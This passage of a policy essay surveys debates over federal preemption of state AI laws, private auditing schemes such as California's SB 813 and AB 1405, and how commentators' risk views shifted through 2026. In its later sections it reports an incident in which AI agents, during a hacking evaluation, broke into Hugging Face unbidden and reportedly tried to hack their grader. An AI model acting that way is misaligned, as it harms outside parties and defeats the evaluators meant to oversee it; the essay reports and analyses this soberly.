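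Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to work with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium. Bullock called their June draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but he opposed it as written. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody could be sure which state laws would survive. He would accept Congress replacing only the three state frontier laws with stronger federal versions. His position is surprisingly close to Ball's, and they disagree mainly over how many other state laws Congress should override.

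The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, came closer to Bullock's version. It covers only developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan planned to go further and let any stricter state law stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a federal minimum would help people in states with no frontier law, but it wouldn't give companies a single set of rules.

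### The case for leaving states alone

State legislators' simplest defense is that Congress hasn't acted. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia made this argument at a panel in December 2026, where he called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that even a three-year ban on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI." Rozenshtein had already answered the argument in 2024, when he said that if Congress passes no safety law, that may simply be the national consensus. But by the same reasoning, the Senate expressed a national consensus when it voted 99 to 1 to leave the states free to regulate.

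Companies already deal with differing state laws, often by following the strictest one everywhere. This doesn't work when laws contradict each other. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. That's a problem, but his example isn't about frontier models, and Congress could fix it without banning other state laws.

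Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports his association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of GDP, so the estimate implies about $3.3 trillion of extra output. Half a percentage point of extra growth a year, Cowen's higher guess for AI's whole effect, would add about $11 trillion over the same decade. State laws would have to prevent about 30 percent of that gain, which is hard to believe when so few of them regulate AI companies.

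The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that preempting every kind of state AI law was probably unnecessary, and that the best case for federal rules was in model development. Rozenshtein's distinction between building AI and using it leads to the same conclusion. This also weakens the patchwork argument, because the states have differed least in their laws on frontier models. Their rules vary much more on schools, insurers, prices and chatbots, and many of those rules concern how people use AI, which Rozenshtein was content to leave to the states.

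None of the three panelists expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia, who had beaten a sitting state senator in a June primary, planned to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

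## Safety measures the optimists accept

Ball supports some of the duties in Fiefia's bill, and several other optimists accept some safety measures. Most of these measures involve disclosure, testing or standards and don't require a company to get permission before building or releasing a model.

Each measure works better against some dangers than others. These dangers include misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with AI; accidents, in which an AI makes a mistake in ordinary use and someone gets hurt; and loss of control, in which an AI acts against its makers' wishes and they can't easily stop it.

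### From research grants to audits

Funding alignment research burdens AI companies the least, because they can ignore the results. Cowen supports this research and has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures, though the program's special round for AI researchers wasn't limited to safety. But in his 2022 talk at St Andrews, he said that nobody seriously expects even 97 percent of AIs to be aligned, and that even if they were, the other 3 percent could multiply and take over. If he's right, people need other safeguards too.

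Technical standards are shared, usually voluntary methods for building or testing something. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend them in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance* as the most promising "second-best" option when ideal rules can't be achieved. Ball also likes standards but doubts that the usual ways of setting them can keep up with AI.

Other measures protect the likely targets of an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. The AI Action Plan that Ball helped draft in 2025 called for federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Screening works no matter whose AI the attacker used, so it avoids the objection that American rules hold back only Americans.

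In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball likes the idea of improving cyber defense by giving large data centers faster federal permits if they adopt strict security. The paper also lists safeguards a society might want from frontier developers, including alignment research, defenses against jailbreaks, public information about risks, and government testing of models for national security dangers before release.

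Ball also accepted published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection when he backed SB 53. His support for government testing is more surprising, given his doubts about officials, but some officials know things about weapons that AI companies don't. The strictest measure he accepts is regular audits by outside experts.

| Measure | Danger it mainly reduces | What it leaves untouched |
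|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Loss of control, some accidents | People who misuse an obedient AI |
| Technical standards | Accidents | Companies that ignore the standards |
| DNA screening | Misuse to make a virus | Attacks that don't need ordered DNA |
| Cyber defense | Hacking and theft of models | Harm from models that companies release themselves |
| Published safety plans | Any danger the plan covers | Companies that promise very little |
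| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Repeated accidents and hidden problems | A disaster nobody saw coming |
| Government testing | Misuse for weapons or hacking | Dangers that appear before officials get the model |
| Outside audits | Any danger, if the company has broken its promises | Dangers nobody knows how to test for |

Most of the evidence for this list comes from Ball, who writes about specific rules far more than the others do. He is a prominent optimist and accepts quite a lot of oversight, but that doesn't show that Caplan or Chau would.

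### Ball's private regulators

Ball wrote his plan for audits while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes private oversight of AI. It would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, whose members include heads of relevant agencies and outside experts.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary technical and legal skills and are independent of the AI industry. Ideally it licenses several, so that they compete.
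3. Each body publishes safety and security standards. An AI developer can apply to one of them for certification or stay out of the system.
4. The body audits each developer it has certified once a year.
5. While a developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which a victim can claim damages.
6. A developer loses this protection if the body finds that it has broken the standards. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
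7. The commission reviews each body periodically and can revoke its license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer certified by that body then loses its protection.

Ball's plan protects the developer of a certified model from lawsuits over misuse, but not over accidents or loss of control. If a criminal used the model to cheat a retiree out of her savings, she could sue the criminal but not the developer. She could still sue the developer if the model escaped during a test and cheated her on its own, and apparently also if it gave her disastrous advice in ordinary use.

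Hanson wants to extend liability for AI failures that hurt outsiders, while Ball wants to limit liability for what customers do, so their views are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

In April 2025, Ball gave an escape from a test as a hypothetical case in which OpenAI should probably be liable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A certificate under Ball's plan probably wouldn't have protected OpenAI from Hugging Face's claims.

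Ball defends protecting AI companies from lawsuits over misuse by comparing AI to the telephone, since victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also worries that a judge or jury with no special knowledge of AI could set the industry back with one bad ruling. Tort lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, since only about half of the money awarded reaches them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company can't easily tell which calls are fraudulent, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious use. Ball's own list includes both kinds of safeguard. He could answer that the private body would enforce them better than a jury, and he may well be right.

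He would also rather regulate companies than individual models. Rules based on the computing power used to train a model missed some early "reasoning models," which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Regulating the whole company would also cover models used only internally, where the company might first lose control of one.

Open models are harder to fit into the plan. Their developers would gain the most from protection against misuse lawsuits, but a private body would struggle to certify safeguards that users can remove. Ball suggests separate standards for open models and admits he doesn't know how to solve the problem.

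### What California passed

Fathom also sponsored a California bill, SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. The bill's March 2025 text came out before Ball's paper. Ball says a major inspiration for his plan was a paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman present SB 813 as a version of the same idea.

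| | Ball's plan, April 2025 | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, signed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | Government commission | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |
| Legal benefit | No tort liability for misuse by others | Defense against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | An audit is evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it |
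| When a body can lose approval | Negligence | A misleading plan, lost independence or significant harm from a certified model, among other reasons | The agency must write procedures by 2028 |

The first version protected AI companies much more than Ball's plan did. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but still puts them on the road. If the AI was certified and a car killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family couldn't win damages from the company or the developer unless the misconduct was intentional. Ball's plan wouldn't protect either of them in this case, because the crash didn't result from misuse.

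Consumer lawyers and children's advocacy groups opposed the bill, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and two tech industry groups. The committee pointed out that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies and expected only a handful of organizations to qualify.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to weaken the protection. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but a victim could present evidence that it hadn't. By October, Fathom was planning another version of the bill with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was gone before the governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

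The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. A completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. California therefore kept the private experts from Ball's proposal but removed the legal incentive he expected to attract developers.

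Some developers may still want an audit. The committee thought greater trust from customers and government buyers might be enough incentive, and Ball thinks a good reputation could matter more to AI companies than an ordinary fine. But a company that already has plenty of customers, or expects to fail the audit, has little reason to volunteer.

The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits after January 1, 2029, must first register with the state. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence, and the state can remove them from its registry if they break the rules.

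An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work at an AI company may still hesitate to write a harsh report about it.

AB 1405 makes auditors more accountable, and SB 813 helps companies find qualified ones. Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Progress has been even slower outside California. A 2026 Virginia law only orders a study of whether such auditing organizations are feasible, according to PolicyRisk.

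### A model that fails its own safety plan

Suppose a company promises in a published plan not to release a model unless its safeguards block 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. A week before release, testers find that the safeguards block only 90 percent.

| Measure | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Nothing, though researchers might have a fix |
| Voluntary technical standards | Stop claiming to meet any standard the model fails |
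| DNA screening | Nothing, since DNA suppliers do the screening |
| Cyber defense | Protect the model from theft |
| Published safety plan, as in SB 53 | Follow the plan, or change it and publish the new version with a reason |
| Incident reports | Probably nothing until something goes wrong |
| Whistleblower protection | Not punish an employee who warns the authorities |
| Government testing | Let officials test the model, if it has agreed to or the law requires it |
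| Audit under California's 2026 laws | Nothing, unless it has hired an auditor, who must then report the failure to the company |
| Ball's certification | Meet the private body's standards or risk losing protection from lawsuits |

A company willing to weaken its plan could still release the model under every measure in the table. Besides requiring disclosure, SB 53 makes a developer comply with its own plan. But if fixing the safeguards took two months and cost the company $300 million in sales, the law's maximum fine of $1 million would do little to deter it from breaking that plan.

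Losing Ball's protection could cost more. If the flawed safeguards created a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion judgment against the company, the expected cost would be $100 million. The delay would be justified only if the chance were above 3 percent. But a company that loses the protection is in the same position as if Ball's system didn't exist, so for misuse, the threat of losing certification is no stronger than the ordinary threat of a lawsuit. Ball's plan adds safety mainly if private bodies set good standards and companies want certification enough to follow them.

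DNA screening might prevent more deaths in this example than any of the disclosure rules. If a terrorist got past the model's safeguards and ordered the DNA for a virus, a supplier that screens its orders could still refuse to make it. Screening wouldn't help if he used a supplier that didn't check its orders, or if he asked the model for help with a cyberattack instead.

### Lenient auditors and later rules

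Even a good standard won't help if auditors don't enforce it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that private bodies competing for customers might lower their standards, creating a "race to the bottom." Something like this happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed.

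Ball expects the license rule to prevent this. If a lax body loses its license because one developer's model causes great harm, its other clients lose their protection too, so careful companies should avoid it. But if most large developers chose the same lax body, officials might be reluctant to revoke its license, because that would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once.

Suppose a strict certifier would earn $10 million a year and a lenient one $20 million, and both discount future income at 10 percent a year. With these invented figures, leniency is more profitable unless the certifier has more than a 10 percent chance of losing its license each year. Catastrophes are rare, so the commission would have to catch lenient certifiers through its own reviews.

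*Liability for misuse of models*, a mostly constructive review of Ball's plan on LessWrong, suggests making certifiers deposit money that they would lose if they did their job badly. In its example, a $110 million deposit would make leniency unprofitable if certifiers had a 5 percent chance of being caught. The review also proposes that certifiers disclose their test methods and results, that developers carry insurance, and that developers lose their protection for very large harms, perhaps those above $50 million to $70 million. Ball had mentioned $500 million as a possible limit.

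When the reviewer asked for a working example of competing private regulators, Ball named the Alternative Investment Market, part of the London Stock Exchange. A company listing its shares there must hire an approved adviser, who checks that it follows the rules and reports any breaches. This shows that such a system can operate, but people can't get rid of their exposure to an engineered virus the way investors can sell shares in a badly run company.

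Auditors may also need more than fees from the companies they examine. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. Under SB 813, a company can't make an auditor's pay depend on the result. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't help an auditor who can't afford to do the work without the company's support.

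Supporters of light-touch measures can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the measures will help officials write better rules later. Officials can't write a good safety standard if they don't know how companies test their models or what goes wrong. Ball expects that as evidence accumulates, lawmakers could set targets for the private bodies, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents among the developers those bodies certify. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's two laws are a first step toward future audit requirements.

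Some optimists see that as a reason for caution. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the free-market Reason Foundation liked the 2025 version of the bill but warned against deciding too early what rules should exist and who should judge whether companies are making an honest effort. Ball had raised a similar concern earlier. A voluntary audit is easier to abandon than a licensing law, but once companies have paid for audits and auditors have built businesses, both may resist a different system.

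The argument that disclosure builds knowledge is sound, but California's new laws will collect less information than they could. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have made the private bodies report every year on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate. Under the signed version, their annual reports must cover their methods, funding and management, but need not include their findings. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their findings to the company, but doesn't require them to publish the findings or send them to the state.

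Lawmakers may therefore learn how auditors test AI without learning how often it fails. The state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies under SB 813, and the first annual reports aren't due until at least a year after it designates an organization. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators might find out more before then.

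## How the writers' views changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made its promise in a September 2026 essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. By then Smith and Ball had become more worried about AI, while Cowen and Caplan had hardly changed their minds about its dangers.

A writer can change their mind about what AI can do, how dangerous it is, or what governments and companies should do about it, and one of these views can change without the others. Someone who learns that AI can now write whole programs may expect more economic growth but no increase in danger. Someone who starts to fear a catastrophe may still think that every proposed law would make it more likely.

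### Smith's tenfold increase

Among the writers who gave numbers, Smith changed his view the most. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 15, 2025), he compared people discussing superintelligence to ants guessing, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills. He wrote that the surest way to prevent a superintelligent AI from killing everyone would be to arrest anybody who tried to build one, but that he preferred to see how far technology could go. The same month, he told Liron Shapira that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1 percent.

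Smith's post of February 13, 2026, which compared life with AI to sleeping next to a tiger, was mainly about what AI can do. He wrote that agents, programs that keep applying AI until a task is done, were taking over much of software engineering. Spotify's co-chief executive had said the company's best developers no longer wrote code. Journalists at CNBC with no coding experience had used AI to copy a commercial app.

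Readers took the post as a change of heart and asked Smith what had happened. He replied a few days later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He said he had always expected something smarter to replace humanity, but had made it sound gloomier than usual because his pet rabbit was sick and he was in a bad mood. He also said he had become "a lot more worried" about a catastrophe that would kill people rather than leave them comfortable and powerless.

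In 2023 he argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity because all they could do was talk. They might persuade people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or teach a terrorist to make a weapon. He now says he missed that computer code is another language, and an easier one to learn because a computer can check whether a program works. An AI that writes and runs its own programs can do harm without a person carrying out every step.

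Smith considered several ways this could go wrong. He thought an army of robots was some way off, because AI would need people to act for it in the physical world for years. He worried more about starvation. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, which he expected AI to write soon, and he thought programmers who depend on AI might forget how to fix it. He cited a randomized trial by Anthropic in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI's help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz than those who coded by hand. But no company has a monopoly on AI, so he thought people could probably use one AI to repair what another had broken.

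Smith most fears that a terrorist will get around a model's safeguards and have it design a set of extremely contagious, lethal viruses, then hack into automated laboratories to make them. As evidence that this is becoming possible, he cites a difficult test on laboratory problems, on which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. That is alarming, but answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Smith admits he is no expert in biology, and the answer he got from an AI model was that AI can't yet replace experimental tests of new viruses.

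Shapira then invited Smith back to discuss what he called a tenfold rise in Smith's P(doom). Smith put the new figure at about 10 percent for either extinction or the collapse of civilization. His earlier figure of 0.1 percent was for extinction alone, and he said his earlier figure for collapse might have been 1 percent. Shapira suggested 5 percent for a disaster from which humanity could never recover, but Smith said he couldn't give a useful number for that.

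The way he reached 10 percent is a reason not to take it too literally. He asked several AI models, whose estimates started at about 1.5 percent, and raised one worry after another until he had "managed to badger them" up to 10. If he had worked as hard on reassuring arguments, their estimates might have fallen instead. He also looked at a 2023 study in which specialists' answers clustered around zero and 10 percent, and decided that people should act as if the 10 percent group were right. That is a cautious way to make decisions, but it doesn't help determine which group is right.

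He used to picture a very capable AI as a kind of god with its own aims, and he still thinks such an AI would be unlikely to kill people. But the agents he saw in early 2026 could work alone for a long time and still follow a person's instructions. He calls this kind of AI a genie and considers it more dangerous than a god because some people will ask it to do terrible things.

Smith mostly fears that people will use an obedient AI to do harm, such as engineering a deadly virus, whereas Yudkowsky fears an AI that disobeys. An AI that did whatever its user wanted would make Smith's scenario more likely. Measures against misuse, such as DNA screening and safeguards that are hard to remove, would help most. Smith says he would lower his estimate of the risk if somebody showed him that deadly viruses are very hard to engineer or that agents are very hard to jailbreak.

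Smith is reassured when agents go off track, because an agent that doesn't always follow orders might also disobey a terrorist, and a small disaster could warn society before a large one. He told Shapira that officials had heard for years that someone might fly planes into buildings but did nothing until September 11, 2001. For the same reason, he thinks Yudkowsky's followers have made catastrophe more likely by warning politicians about something that has never happened.

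New evidence accounts for only part of Smith's change. Much of it seems to have come from paying attention to a danger he already knew about. When Shapira asked what figure he would have given a year earlier, Smith first said "probably about ten percent," then explained that he meant if he had known what agents would be like. Agents had improved quickly. But bioweapons were already on his 2023 list of ways humanity could die, and the virology test came out months before he wrote in December that he was "not very afraid." He says he had spent too much time on the scenarios that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had told him to think about.

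He told Shapira that a 10 percent risk was "high enough to justify drastic action," but he didn't propose a policy based on his higher estimate and said he didn't know whether pausing AI was the right action. He thought people needed to be more scared. A couple of years earlier, he said, he would have called them about scared enough.

### Ball before he joined OpenAI

Ball's change is harder to measure, because he rarely gives probabilities. In August 2024 he didn't think AI was dangerous enough to justify SB 1047, but the following year he supported SB 53. In between, according to Wiblin, he was impressed by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

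SB 53 was much narrower than the vetoed bill, and Ball had proposed similar rules soon after the veto, so someone could oppose the earlier bill and support SB 53 without changing his mind. Ball's support for SB 53 is therefore better evidence that he had raised his estimate of what AI could do than that he had changed his views on regulation. In September 2025, he still thought an AI was unlikely to decide to attack humanity and considered most proposed AI rules premature.

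Over the next few months Ball wrote in his newsletter about agents and then about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He published two posts on recursive self-improvement in February 2026, the second subtitled "What is the policymaker to do?" Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about the same process in 2008, when it was entirely hypothetical.

Ball told Axios on June 18 that he was joining OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. He has worked at OpenAI since July 6, so any views he has expressed since then are those of an OpenAI employee.

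### The attack on Hugging Face and the call to slow down

In July 2026, within days of his arrival, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, although nobody had asked them to. This incident did more than any other to change the debate. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test would score them.

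In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei described the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down. He wrote that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack their grader. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

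He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take in strict order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

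Amodei doesn't want to halt training or technical progress. He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. So he agrees with those who said safety researchers needed powerful AI to study, but thinks the researchers now have it.

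Amodei also expects more from AI than most of the optimists do. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, while Cowen guessed in 2023 that AI might bring cures for most cancers in 30 years. If Amodei is right, a year's delay would lead to many more deaths than Cowen's forecast implies. Amodei wants to slow down anyway, so he must think the extra safety is worth a great deal.

### Ball's case against racing

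Ball had called for an end to the AI "race" shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. In a social media post reported in Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that human experts could no longer guarantee, or soon wouldn't be able to, that frontier AI systems would not act dangerously and unpredictably. He saw no sense in racing toward that result and asked whether he should envy another country for building uncontrollable machines sooner. He wanted more diplomacy, and he wanted governments to work as partners on alignment, security and monitoring.

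In 2024 Ball objected to SB 1047 because he thought it would make developers guarantee that their models were safe, which nobody could do. He still thinks nobody can, but by September 2026 he treated this as a reason for countries to stop racing. That position is hard to reconcile with many optimists' argument that America can't slow down because of China.

He didn't call for a pause, which he had considered effectively impossible a year earlier, and he kept his preference for narrow rules.

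In October Dean Ball gave a lecture at Harvard, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He expected AI-related cyberattacks to get worse in "severity, scale, and speed," and governments to build much of their AI policy "in a state of crisis." In 2025 he had wanted government mostly to react to problems once they were clear. He now seemed to expect that it would have little choice but to react, and he didn't present this as desirable.

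Most of the lecture was about a different danger. Ball said many people in the AI industry quietly assume that machines will inevitably end up running companies and governments. He called this the "silent consensus" and said he despised it. As evidence against it, he said that people told five or ten years ago what today's AI could do would have expected much higher unemployment than there is. The Harvard Crimson also reported his concession that many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors.

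*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical article in The Harvard Salient, goes further. It says Ball supports limiting what AI systems may do, restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalizing the industry. It argues that this would give a monopoly to a few companies, presumably including OpenAI. If the account is accurate, Ball has moved a long way from his 2024 defense of open models and his fear of concentrated power. But the summary is hostile, and in the Crimson's version, the loss of liberal principles depends on a future that Ball thinks people can avoid.

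OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture in November. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball says the views are his own and not necessarily the company's. He also says that AI systems had just found serious flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, which some people were calling "Black October." The people who disclosed the flaws were trying to get them fixed before attackers could use them, so AI was helping defenders as well as attackers.

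### Smith's doubts about slowing down

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on November 20, 2026, Smith argues that if AI will one day improve itself almost instantly to godlike levels, slowing progress would only delay that day. Halving the speed of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. People could use the extra time to see their families and try new restaurants, he writes. He thinks a frightened world could agree to slow AI down, but doesn't believe it could stop AI completely.

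In December 2025 he opposed a ban on the grounds that giving up a technology out of fear would mean stagnation, but in November 2026 his reason was that a complete halt wouldn't work. The first argument applies even to a ban that governments could enforce, whereas someone who makes the second might welcome a ban that worked.

Smith's argument against pacing is strongest if the explosion is sudden and alignment research can't prepare for it. He concedes that pacing might work if AI progresses steadily, as he thinks it has so far. Pacing could also help with the danger he fears most, because two extra years would be enough to extend DNA screening, improve laboratory security and stockpile protective equipment, none of which requires solving alignment before the explosion.

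Smith had also persuaded the futurist Ramez Naam, a skeptic of the intelligence explosion, to write a guest post after a long private debate, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). As Smith summarizes it, Naam argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last, and that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated, which contradicts Amodei.

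METR reached a different conclusion after studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's progress had accelerated in late 2025 and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Smith leaves the question open. He points out that the data aren't public and that METR used Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

### Cowen, Caplan and Pethokoukis

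Cowen's confidence that AI will keep improving has grown. In August 2026, about a month before Amodei's essay, he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. He allowed that AI stocks might be in a bubble and that one or more big AI companies could go bankrupt. But he said the foundation on which companies build AI models would survive, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. He said politics and the economy would affect exactly how fast AI improves, but less than what he calls the logic of AI itself.

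This is a fairly confident forecast from someone who recommended radical agnosticism in 2023. It hasn't changed his view of the economy, since his growth forecast in May 2026 was at the top of the range he gave three years earlier. It doesn't seem to have changed his view of the danger either. At the end of 2025 he was still saying that worried people had to prove their case, and in August 2026 he repeated his challenge to bet against the market.

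When Shapira and Wright discussed that challenge in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, one chapter was titled "Tyler Cowen: National Treasure, Net Negative on AI."

An event like the attack on Hugging Face would hardly affect the result of Cowen's test. The attack cost very little, so it gave investors no reason to sell stocks, and anyone who had bought puts to prepare for an AI disaster would have gained nothing from it. But it showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate in breaking the law without instructions. A test based on market crashes can miss this kind of warning, and Smith thinks societies usually learn about danger from such warnings.

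Caplan's view of the danger hasn't visibly changed since his bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. In April 2026, three months before the attack, he said that he scoffed at the prospect of extinction. Pethokoukis was still arguing in February that adoption would be slow. Neither statement can show what its author thought of the attack or of Amodei's essay. Pethokoukis could accept everything METR reported and still expect hospitals to take years to adopt AI, because the attack showed what agents can do but not how quickly businesses will use them.

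Hanson advised waiting until AI's problems were concrete. A break-in at a particular company is clearly concrete, and it also fits his proposal to extend liability for AI failures that hurt outsiders.

| Writer | What AI can do | How dangerous it is | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 2023: language models can only talk. 2026: agents can do long tasks alone | Collapse or extinction: from about 1 percent to about 10 | Late 2025: opposes a ban. Late 2026: thinks a full halt impossible and a slowdown of little use |
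| Ball | 2025: impressed by reasoning models. 2026: writes about AI that builds AI | 2025: an AI attack on humanity is unlikely. 2026: experts can't guarantee safety | 2024: opposes SB 1047. 2025: backs SB 53. 2026: wants countries to stop racing |
| Cowen | 2023: transformative. 2026: "not much" can slow it | 2023: extinction a "distant possibility." Late 2025: still asks for proof | Go ahead, and fund alignment research |
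| Caplan | Will take decades to have its full effect | Scoffs at extinction, as before | No visible change |
| Pethokoukis | Technology may move fast, but businesses won't | No visible change | No visible change |

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some people who favor fast progress supported pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's essay. The writer Venkatesh Rao wrote *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Accelerationists want technology to advance as quickly as possible, but they can consistently support a short slowdown now if they think a disaster would lead to a much longer one.

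The commentator Richard Hanania expected a slowdown but did not become alarmed about AI. In September, he wrote in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that it would be surprising if events didn't lead to a slowdown. In November, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he still called AI a normal technology and preferred market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry.

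Others noticed that the companies asking for a slowdown might profit from it. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the companies might be sincere but said a slower pace would also help them strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself.

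*America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in The Blaze, argued that large firms can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than their competitors. It also pointed out that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization." This is a poor example because, by the article's own account, OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam.

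Amodei's second step deserves the most suspicion. Economists are usually wary when leading companies want to agree on how fast to improve their products, because the agreement can protect them from competition. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. The first step, letting outsiders watch a company's work, exposes the company to criticism and does little to hold back its competitors.

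Alexander replied to the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also said the leaders of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

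Alexander offers good evidence that the fear is genuine. A particular plan could still favor Anthropic, because a sincere person can propose rules that happen to help his company. His evidence therefore counts more against people who call the warnings a marketing trick than against Karpf and Thompson, who both allowed for sincerity.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker answered the complaint about big companies by arguing that their market power can make AI safer. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he said there was no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. He still thinks AI carries risk, which he says companies can reduce by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous. These precautions cost money, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders stopped alone, their competitors would catch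 up and everyone would take bigger risks.

Decker thinks the market power that The Blaze objects to makes caution possible. He argues against stopping unilaterally, which Amodei doesn't propose. His argument is a fairly good one for coordinated pacing, provided that the companies trailing the leaders join in.

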